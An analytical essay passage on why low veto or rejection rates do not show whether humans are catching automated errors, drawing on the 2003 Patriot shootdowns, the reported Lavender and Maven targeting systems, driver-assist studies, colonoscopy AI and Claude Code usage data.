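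The loss rate is much lower if the denominator is friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition sorties at 41,000. Two losses in 41,000 is about one in 20,000, or 0.005%, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. The board adds that the 60 Patriot units in the area had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

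Both figures are correct. A pilot planning a mission would want the risk per flight, one in 20,000, while a commander who has just heard that a battery has fired would find the 18% more useful, because it is the share of launches that were mistakes. The two figures differ so much because the batteries had only nine real missiles to engage. The Army could have cited the one in 20,000 as evidence of an excellent system, but that figure would have been almost no help to an operator deciding whether to believe the next missile symbol on her screen.

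Neither figure is the error base rate, *e*, or says anything direct about the catch rate, *h*. The 11 engagements are only those that went ahead. In the notation used earlier, the share of completed engagements that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *v*)

and the Army has published no count of the engagements that crews stopped. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Many probably vanished before the system could announce an attack, and standby launchers would have blocked others without a veto. But suppose that crews vetoed 200 of them. The table compares that invented case with one in which they vetoed nothing.

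| | No vetoes | 200 correct vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement announcements | 11 | 211 |
| Wrong engagements announced | 2 | 202 |
| Wrong engagements that went ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Share of completed engagements that were wrong | 18% | 18% |
| Error base rate, *e* | 18% | 96% |
| Catch rate, *h* | 0% | 99% |

In one column the crews caught none of the machine's errors, and in the other they caught nearly all the errors of a very unreliable machine. The loss of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements fits both columns, so it doesn't prove that nobody was checking. Riggs gives some reason to think that the crews' actual performance was somewhere in between. Before the invasion, he saw a crew watching what appeared to be an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. Soldiers told him that they had nearly shot down an F/A-18.

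The nine successful engagements don't establish how carefully crews checked either. A crew that believed every missile symbol would have fired at all nine missiles and at both aircraft. After the first interception of the war, one soldier told Riggs that he had initially wondered whether the missile was real. He had at least doubted the machine, but the outcome doesn't show that.

### Why nobody stopped the attacks

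Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, suspected both complacency and automation bias among operators. He asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, report that he also worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation".

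The laboratory's team partly agreed. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that the crews relied too much on the automation. But he traces this to designers who automated every function they could and left people to watch for mistakes, and to commanders and trainers who taught crews to trust the system. On this account, the missing objections do point to rubber-stamping, but more conscientious operators with the same training would have done little better.

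The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, under procedures better suited to heavy missile attacks than to skies full of friendly aircraft. The board gave at least as much weight to the information crews lacked. The encrypted transponder system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and batteries received little data from other radars. When an aircraft didn't reply, the crew therefore had weaker evidence that it was hostile than they may have supposed, and few other ways to check.

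Hawley and colleagues report that an Army board of inquiry also criticised the training, concluding that such a deadly weapon needed better-trained crews. But according to Hawley, the board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because he did not end the engagement after the missiles launched, though he had enough evidence to do so. This would make the missing veto an individual failure. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation may have gone no further.

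Hawley considers it a case of hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. Patriot crews can destroy an interceptor in flight, but White was dead six seconds after he radioed that he had seen the launch, according to UPI. In roughly that time, the director would have had to notice that his order had fired the missiles, change his mind about a track that two batteries had reported, and send the command to destroy the missiles. He had a better chance to prevent the shootdown earlier, when someone could have checked the track's speed before he made the launchers ready. A reviewer could fairly criticise him for readying them without that check, though he believed he would have another decision to make before anything fired.

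Hawley also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. In his account, electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker, and found White's aircraft nearby. Central Command says the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. If so, a check of the track's speed might have revealed the error, whereas a track created by interference might have looked like that of a real missile. The data recorders in White's case were not working, according to Riggs, so investigators could not replay what the crew had seen.

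Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference to either shootdown, because the transponder problems left them so little time and information. He blames an acquisition process in which soldiers tested the software only when it was too late to redesign it. His argument fits the crew that shot down the Tornado fairly well. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, since the battery to the south looked at the flight data and held fire. But that battery was farther from the supposed impact point and had more time, so its decision is weaker evidence of what the crew near Karbala could have done.

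*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists three things an operator must be able to do for her supervision to mean much: understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, form an adequate picture of the situation, and question the machine's decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked an adequate picture. In the other shootdown, the tactical director did not understand, when he gave his order, what it would cause the system to do. In both cases, the Army had discouraged operators from questioning the machine.

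There may also have been a case in which nobody was at the controls to object. UPI repeats a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode before its radar locked on to the F-16.

### A second clean record

After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could fire only with specific approval from an Air Force controller, and getting it often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. The units launched no more missiles during the invasion and hit no more friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed them from combat, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles for them to stop. We can therefore learn as little about the software or the crews from the clean record after 2 April as from the record of 1991.

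The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system attacks a track. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but separates readiness from permission to fire. With it, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case could have made the launchers ready without starting an attack. Weapon Safe can't prevent a mistaken attack if the crew consents because it believes a false track. And since an attack now requires explicit consent, an operator can refuse one by doing nothing, which makes a count of vetoes even less informative.

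The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire and began including incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now teach operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomes this acceptance that the system can be wrong, but says that training is still too short and that soldiers change jobs before they become proficient.

Hawley also reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not practised. This is worrying because it suggests that crews became better at recognising the failures that killed the three airmen than at recognising new ones. Hawley gives no count of the errors or of the opportunities to make them, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate from his report. Testers may also make events harder than most of what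 crews meet on duty.

### Two events and a contrast

Two shootdowns are too few to estimate how often crews miss errors, and they are not independent samples. Both happened in the same war, with the same weapon, training and unreliable transponder system, but their immediate causes differed. The Tornado had a broken transponder and met criteria that were too broad, while the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false or misread track and an order that had an unexpected effect. Fixing only what went wrong with the Tornado in March would not have saved the F/A-18 in April. After the first shootdown, a British commander assured his crews that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

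Investigators also had much more reason to examine the two failures than the nine successes. In the failures, they found crews who trusted the system, had little time and lacked information. Crews in the successful engagements probably worked under many of the same conditions. The investigations are therefore good evidence that these conditions can lead to a wrong attack, but poor evidence of how often they do.

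The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a different kind of mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. They fired about four minutes after it first appeared on radar. Ding argues that the display was partly to blame. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether that altitude was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. Telling the crew to distrust the computer would have been bad advice, because its altitude readings were good evidence that the aircraft was not attacking.

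## Reports of quick approval in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire when its operator does nothing. During Israel's war in Gaza and the US war with Iran in 2026, officers reportedly approved targets proposed by software, and no target could be attacked until someone approved it. These are consent systems, but a very low rejection rate raises the same question as a very low veto rate.

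The earlier equation also applies here if *v* is the share of proposals that reviewers reject, *e* the share that are wrong, and *h* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject. But the reason for haste is different. An air-defence operator has only seconds because a missile is on its way. An officer approving an air strike on a house can often wait an hour, although the target may move. If she decides in seconds, the most likely reason is that her superiors want many targets approved quickly.

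### Officers' accounts of Lavender

The best-known allegations appeared in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he identified only by initials.

Early in the war, according to the article, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One officer said that people were often only a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. According to the article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces,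 reviewers did this even though they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. It also rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

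The reply gives no review time, error rate or number of rejected targets. It describes what the rules require, while Abraham's sources described what they say officers did, so parts of both accounts could be true. Approving a strike in 20 seconds might be reasonable if an analyst had already studied the raw intelligence on the man. If those 20 seconds were the only check, the officer was rubber-stamping, because confirming that a target is male doesn't show whether he is a militant. Records of which files analysts opened, and when, could show whether the earlier study took place.

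Outsiders don't have those records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. The amount of press coverage doesn't help much either, because several outlets can rely on the same few witnesses. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 and its sister publication Local Call shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian.

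### A check on the machine

The 10% figure reportedly comes from checking a sample of the people Lavender had marked, which estimates *e*. The check provides no evidence about *h*, because the result would be the same whether the approving officers later rejected every mistaken name or none.

The army could have measured *h*, the officers' catch rate, with little extra work. Suppose Lavender had wrongly marked 30 of the 300 people in the sample, an error rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. Intelligence staff could then have put those 30 names into the officers' ordinary queue, blocked any approval from leading to a strike, and counted the rejections. If officers had rejected 3 of the 30, their estimated catch rate would have been 10%, with an interval of about 2% to 27%. This seeded-error test would have used Lavender's real mistakes, so nobody would have needed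 to invent realistic ones.

Even without such a test, *e* sets the maximum catch rate for any given rejection rate. The table applies an error rate of 10% to 10,000 proposals.

| Share of proposals rejected | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 900 |
| 5% | 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 100% | 0 |

If officers rejected almost nothing, almost every mistaken name went through, and about one approved target in ten was wrong. But this conclusion depends on the rejection rate, which is missing. One officer's description, "rubber stamp", suggests a rejection rate near the top of the table, but it is not a count.

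Checking a target's sex could have caught some errors, because the army presumably treated a woman on the list as a sign that Lavender had made a mistake. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 wrongly marked people were women. An officer who checked every target's sex perfectly, and nothing else, would have a catch rate of 5% and a rejection rate of 0.5%. Spending more time checking sex would not raise either rate.

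The 10% figure also depends on what counts as an error. In Abraham's account, it refers to people wrongly marked as militants. He also reports that the army systematically attacked people in their homes, usually at night with their families present. If strikes that did excessive harm to those families also count as errors, the rate could be well above 10%. The IDF says it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive harm.

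Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is another reason to expect errors in what reviewers received, but it doesn't show how many of those errors the reviewers caught.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan and coordinate attacks. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting and on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The officials said that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts,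 and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This average is not based on timing any reviewer. If 20 reviewers had worked in parallel, each could have spent nearly half an hour on every target they reviewed. Staff had also begun choosing targets before the first day. The "several minutes" refers to preparing lists, not approving them, so neither figure is comparable to the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. However, the officials said that the order for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise targets, and that the rush contributed to a disastrous mistake.

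### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and stood on land that had once been part of the base.

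The deaths and the school's location are well documented. There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles, including a preliminary military review and the accounts of officials in the later investigation, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, though this is not a court's verdict.

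Outdated data is the most likely cause. The officials said US intelligence still classified the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with that label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials also blamed the rush, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and overreliance on AI.

According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. People had left the mistake in the database long before the software ranked the target. It is less clear whether Maven made the strike more likely, because planners working by hand from the same database might also have chosen a building listed as the Guard's.

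Nobody outside the government can check the officials' account against the investigation. The officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* had relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review. As of 4 December, there was no news of the main report's release.

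### What a careful reviewer could have seen

A recent satellite image might have been enough to save the school. Commercial images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News reports that reviews of the building in later years did not lead anyone to update that database.

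So a reviewer's chance of catching the error depended on which of these sources she could see. She would have had a good chance if she had a current image and a few minutes to study it. If she saw only the label in Maven, the target would have appeared as a Revolutionary Guard facility beside a Revolutionary Guard base, which looks consistent. The Straits Times also lists outdated imagery among the investigators' findings, so even a reviewer who checked an image may have seen an old one, in which case its date would have been her best clue.

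Hindsight probably makes the school look more obvious than it was. Anyone who looks at the 2018 image today already knows it shows a school, and military bases have football pitches too. The Pentagon could test this by mixing the image with pictures of real military sites and showing them to imagery specialists who don't know the case. If half the specialists first saw the label "Revolutionary Guard facility", the test would also show how much the label affected their judgement.

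A US target normally passes through six groups: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each group had an independent 50% chance of noticing the school, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But most of them probably relied on the same database entry, so their approvals may have amounted to little more than one check. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, did not review the site. The investigation's officials could not say whether the team's checks would have raised doubts.

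Some of the command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who did not know why staff expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Staff who thought the software was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves. This resembles complacency, except that staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that was not part of its function.

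### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. These checks are meant to happen before Maven recommends a target. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 22 September on the changes.

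If the new check works, human reviewers will have fewer bad targets to reject. But once Maven flags some stale data, staff who had wrongly expected it to do so all along may look less closely at any target it doesn't flag. If the check compares a target only with other entries in the same database, it could also miss an error like the one at Minab, where the analyst's note was in a different system.

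The Pentagon could find a minimum for *e* by running the new check on the targets from 28 February. If the check flagged 30 of 1,000 targets and analysts confirmed that 20 were wrong, at least 2% of that day's attacks would have been mistakes. For now, the minimum is about one in 1,000, or 0.1%, based on the school strike. Investigators examined that strike because so many children died, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the others were wrong.

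### What an approval proves

In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified about military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted tests of such systems to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt them.

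Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. He also warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can help people verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Software that compared old and new pictures of Minab might have found the school.

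The Pentagon's policy is still its 2023 directive on human judgment in the use of force. Mysyshyn's argument is compatible with that policy and with the Pentagon official's earlier assurance, about the April targeting doctrine, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A person may approve every strike, with full authority to refuse, without having seen anything that would give them a reason to refuse. It is also unclear how far the directive applies in these cases, because it governs weapons, while Maven is software that helps people choose what to attack.

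An outsider judging the reviewers would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how many proposals people rejected, and why, and would need an estimate of *e*. The reasons matter because commanders also leave out valid targets. Suppose Maven proposed 1,200 targets and US forces struck 1,000. Of the other 200, commanders dropped 150 because they had too few missiles, and reviewers rejected 50 as mistakes. Counting all 200 as rejections gives a rate of about 17%, but reviewers objected to only about 4% of the proposals.

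Without those counts, the school strike shows only that at least one wrong target passed every stage of review. Reviewers might have caught 99 other errors that day, or none, so we can't conclude from the strike that they rarely objected. The Lavender testimony supports a stronger suspicion because it describes both a known error rate and a check that could not have found most errors. However, it comes from a few unnamed officers, and the IDF disputes it.

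Some errors that people catch would also be missing from a count of rejected targets. Keating describes a CNN report that US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship during the war because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. It is unclear from the report whether a routine check caught it or someone noticed it by chance.

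A military may not know which of its strikes involved AI. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an article arguing for binding rules on autonomous weapons, reports that the US defence department could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include any involvement of AI. That would help identify strikes to investigate, but the reports would still omit the targets that reviewers rejected, because those cause no casualties.

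## How trust and veto rates change over long deployments

The accounts from Gaza and Iran cover single days or the early part of a war. A crew that works with the same weapon for a year will probably veto less at the end than at the start, whether it has learned that the weapon is reliable or has stopped checking.

### What an uneventful record teaches an operator

An operator may start out knowing nothing about her battery's error rate and treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By the rule of succession, after *n* correct engagements in a row she should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1% after 98 correct engagements and 0.1% after 998. It would be odd to criticise an operator whose trust grows at this rate, because she is learning from experience.

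The operator usually knows only that nobody complained about an attack, which may still have been wrong. Suppose 2% of announcements are wrong, she checks none of them, and only one wrong attack in ten comes to light. Of 1,000 announcements, 20 are wrong and she hears about two. She would put the error rate at about 0.2%, a tenth of its true value. While she was checking announcements, she had her own evidence of how often the machine erred. After she stops, attacks that draw no complaints keep raising her trust, even though they are much weaker evidence.

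Checking also seldom finds anything. If an operator sees 20 announcements a week and catches 80% of errors, she catches one about every three weeks when 2% of announcements are wrong. When 0.2% are wrong, she catches one about every seven months for the same amount of work. In the cockpit experiments, volunteers who had other tasks were missing most of the software's failures within half an hour, and an operator on a long deployment has months in which to take on other tasks.

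An operator who finds one error every seven months also loses practice. She rarely has to trace a suspicious track back to a civil air corridor, so she will probably get slower at it. Each check then takes up more of the ten-second countdown, which gives her another reason to skip it.

To tell justified learning from complacency, we need to know where an operator has cut back her checks and what evidence she had for doing so. An operator who has confirmed over hundreds of tracks that the machine identifies drones correctly in clear weather can reasonably stop examining those tracks. If she spends the time on tracks near the air route, she may even catch a larger share of the machine's errors. A complacent operator checks less everywhere, including in conditions where she has never seen evidence that the machine is reliable.

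### Three histories behind the same decline

Suppose a battery's operators veto 200 of every 10,000 announcements in January and 20 of every 10,000 in December. The table gives three hypothetical histories that would produce this decline. Each cell shows the number of outcomes per 10,000 announcements, first for January and then for December.

| | Machine improves | Operator stops objecting to correct engagements | Operator stops checking |
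|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 200 → 20 | 200 → 20 | 200 → 20 |
| Error base rate, *e* | 2% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 2% → 2% |
| Catch rate, *h* | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 10% |
| Wrong engagements announced | 200 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 200 → 200 |
| Wrong engagements vetoed | 160 → 16 | 16 → 16 | 160 → 20 |
| Correct engagements vetoed | 40 → 4 | 184 → 4 | 40 → 0 |
| Wrong engagements that went ahead | 40 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 40 → 180 |
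| Share of vetoes that were right | 80% → 80% | 8% → 80% | 80% → 100% |

In December, the battery whose operator stopped checking carries out 45 times as many wrong attacks as either of the other two. But all of that operator's vetoes are correct, so a reviewer who examined only the vetoed engagements would conclude that this operator had the best judgement of the three.

Improved accuracy can't explain the whole decline. If the operator had kept vetoing correct engagements at January's rate, December would still have had about 57 vetoes per 10,000, so she must also have vetoed correct engagements less often. That could easily happen if the same software update also removed the glitches that had made good tracks look suspicious.

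Reviewers could identify the operator who stopped checking by looking for errors in 500 random announcements from December. They would expect to find about 10 in her case and about one in each of the other two histories. A trainer could also plant 20 errors in January and another 20 in December. The operator who stopped checking would catch about 16 in January and 2 in December, while the others would catch about 16 both times. Records of which displays the operator opened would also help.

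Both batteries end the year with identical figures, so no measurement made in December can show whether the machine improved or the operator stopped objecting to correct engagements. Reviewers would need to go back to January's vetoes, of which 80% were right where the machine later improved and 8% were right where the operator later stopped objecting. The risk to a pilot flying past in December is the same in both cases, but a commander deciding whether to install the same software elsewhere would want to know whether it had reduced errors at all.

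To learn how often operators caught planted errors early in a deployment, an army has to begin testing then, before anyone suspects a problem. It can review the vetoes from that period later if it kept the recordings.

### Drivers who were supposed to watch the road

Drivers do a similar kind of supervision in cars that steer and control their own speed but require the driver to watch the road. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people around Boston Volvos with such a system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks each. Cameras recorded how much of the time drivers were using a phone, eating or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

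Two unrequested software updates arrived during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent distracted on motorways and similar roads.

| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving unaided, weeks 1–2 | Driving unaided, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
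| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in the two earlier groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided, but after two weeks they were more distracted with it. This is what one would expect if uneventful miles increase trust, but the finding rests on little data. The two groups used Pilot Assist so little that their figures for the second fortnight come from about 1.6 hours of recorded driving in total, with roughly 20 minutes of distraction among 20 people. For the group that drove before the updates, the statistical results were also consistent with no change.

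The drivers who came after both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Likewise, if a battery's veto rate has been flat for a year, its crew may have been inattentive all year, and anyone looking only for a decline would miss this.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) spent a month following 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. When the steering wheel did not detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated to louder alarms, and the car eventually slowed to a stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which worked on the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that escalated warnings per 1,000 miles fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks.

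A safety manager with only that number would wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive. First reminders rose by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road or doing something else. They had learned to nudge the wheel just in time. An army that made its operators press a key every few minutes to prove they were awake might see missed presses fall for the same reason.

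Only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the car locking the driver out of Autopilot. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. An average across a crew could similarly hide one operator who needs attention, or let that operator make the whole crew look careless.

The two studies give good reason to expect that people's attention can change within weeks, but neither measured how many of the car's errors drivers caught. Inattention doesn't always lead to missed errors, because a driver who looks at her phone for five seconds on an empty motorway usually misses nothing.

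### Doctors working without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who use such software become worse at finding adenomas without it.

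Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

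Like a veto rate, the adenoma detection rate can fall for two reasons. Doctors may miss more adenomas, or a smaller share of patients may have them. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

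In the later period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, which was also lower than the rate for unaided examinations in the earlier period. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have become less careful in general and the software made up only part of the loss. The adjusted comparison was too imprecise to establish that AI-assisted examinations were worse than the earlier ones.

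*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, identified this as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the effect. In that trial, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers recorded the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

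| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but the trial did not show that they kept the gain.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a decline among experienced doctors, since its 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. These studies are too uncertain to tell an army whether its operators will lose their skills in three months.

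In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating every loss of practice as harmful. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can turn their attention to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe if the institution doesn't preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or misleading. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as generating a hypothesis for trials to test.

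The argument is less reassuring for a missile crew than for a hospital. Under management by exception, the operator's main job is to recognise when the machine's output is misleading, so she can't safely trade that skill for another. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of people's performance with and without it, and both remedies would still suit a missile battery. A crew could classify recorded tracks with the machine's labels hidden, and its commander could track the results each quarter.

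### Programmers who stop approving every step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running computer programs, moving from management by consent to management by exception. By default, the user approves each action (management by consent), but she can turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something goes wrong (management by exception).

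Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns (single stretches of work) among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. People who had simply stopped watching would have interrupted less, so a fall in manual approvals is not enough on its own to show that people grow careless with experience.

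Users interrupted more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, which is some evidence that the interruptions were better targeted and went where people were needed. But this pattern covers users in general, and experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

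A user who is asked to approve each action can object by refusing one, so she has less need to interrupt. The increase in interruptions among experienced users may partly replace those refusals. An analyst would have to add refusals and interruptions to find out whether experienced users objected more overall. Judging whether they objected at the right moments would also require knowing how many of the agent's errors they caught.

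Anthropic grouped users by experience rather than following the same people over time. Users who reached 750 sessions had kept using the product, and they may have differed from the others from the start. The results are still evidence against treating every drop in approvals as neglect, but they don't show that experienced users caught a larger share of errors.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions seem to have fallen because the agent improved, which we can infer because Anthropic measured success as well as interventions. However, Anthropic used its own AI to judge which tasks had succeeded, so the success measure is less independent than we would like.

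Programmers can also usually test an agent's work and undo it, which a missile crew can't do with a launch. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Letting an agent run for ten minutes and then correcting it may therefore be good supervision in programming, but an operator who reviews a missile launch ten minutes later is too late to stop it.

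### What is different about a weapon crew

The drivers, doctors and programmers used their systems regularly, but a battery may go months without announcing an engagement. If it announces ten a year and operators veto 2% of them, the log will show about one veto every five years. With so few vetoes, nobody could detect a fall in the rate to 0.2%. The crew's skill and attention can change greatly over a winter with no log entries, so an inspector should check how old the evidence about a crew is, as well as how much of it there is.

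Crew rotation can also change a battery's veto rate. Suppose the night crew vetoes 36 of every 1,000 announcements, the day crew vetoes 4, and each handles half of them. The battery's rate is 20 per 1,000. If a new schedule gives all the work to the day crew, the rate drops to 4 even though neither crew behaves differently. A newly arrived crew might look more carefully because it is not yet bored. It can also adopt its predecessors' confidence without having seen the evidence for it, which may partly explain why trust in Patriot grew after 1991.

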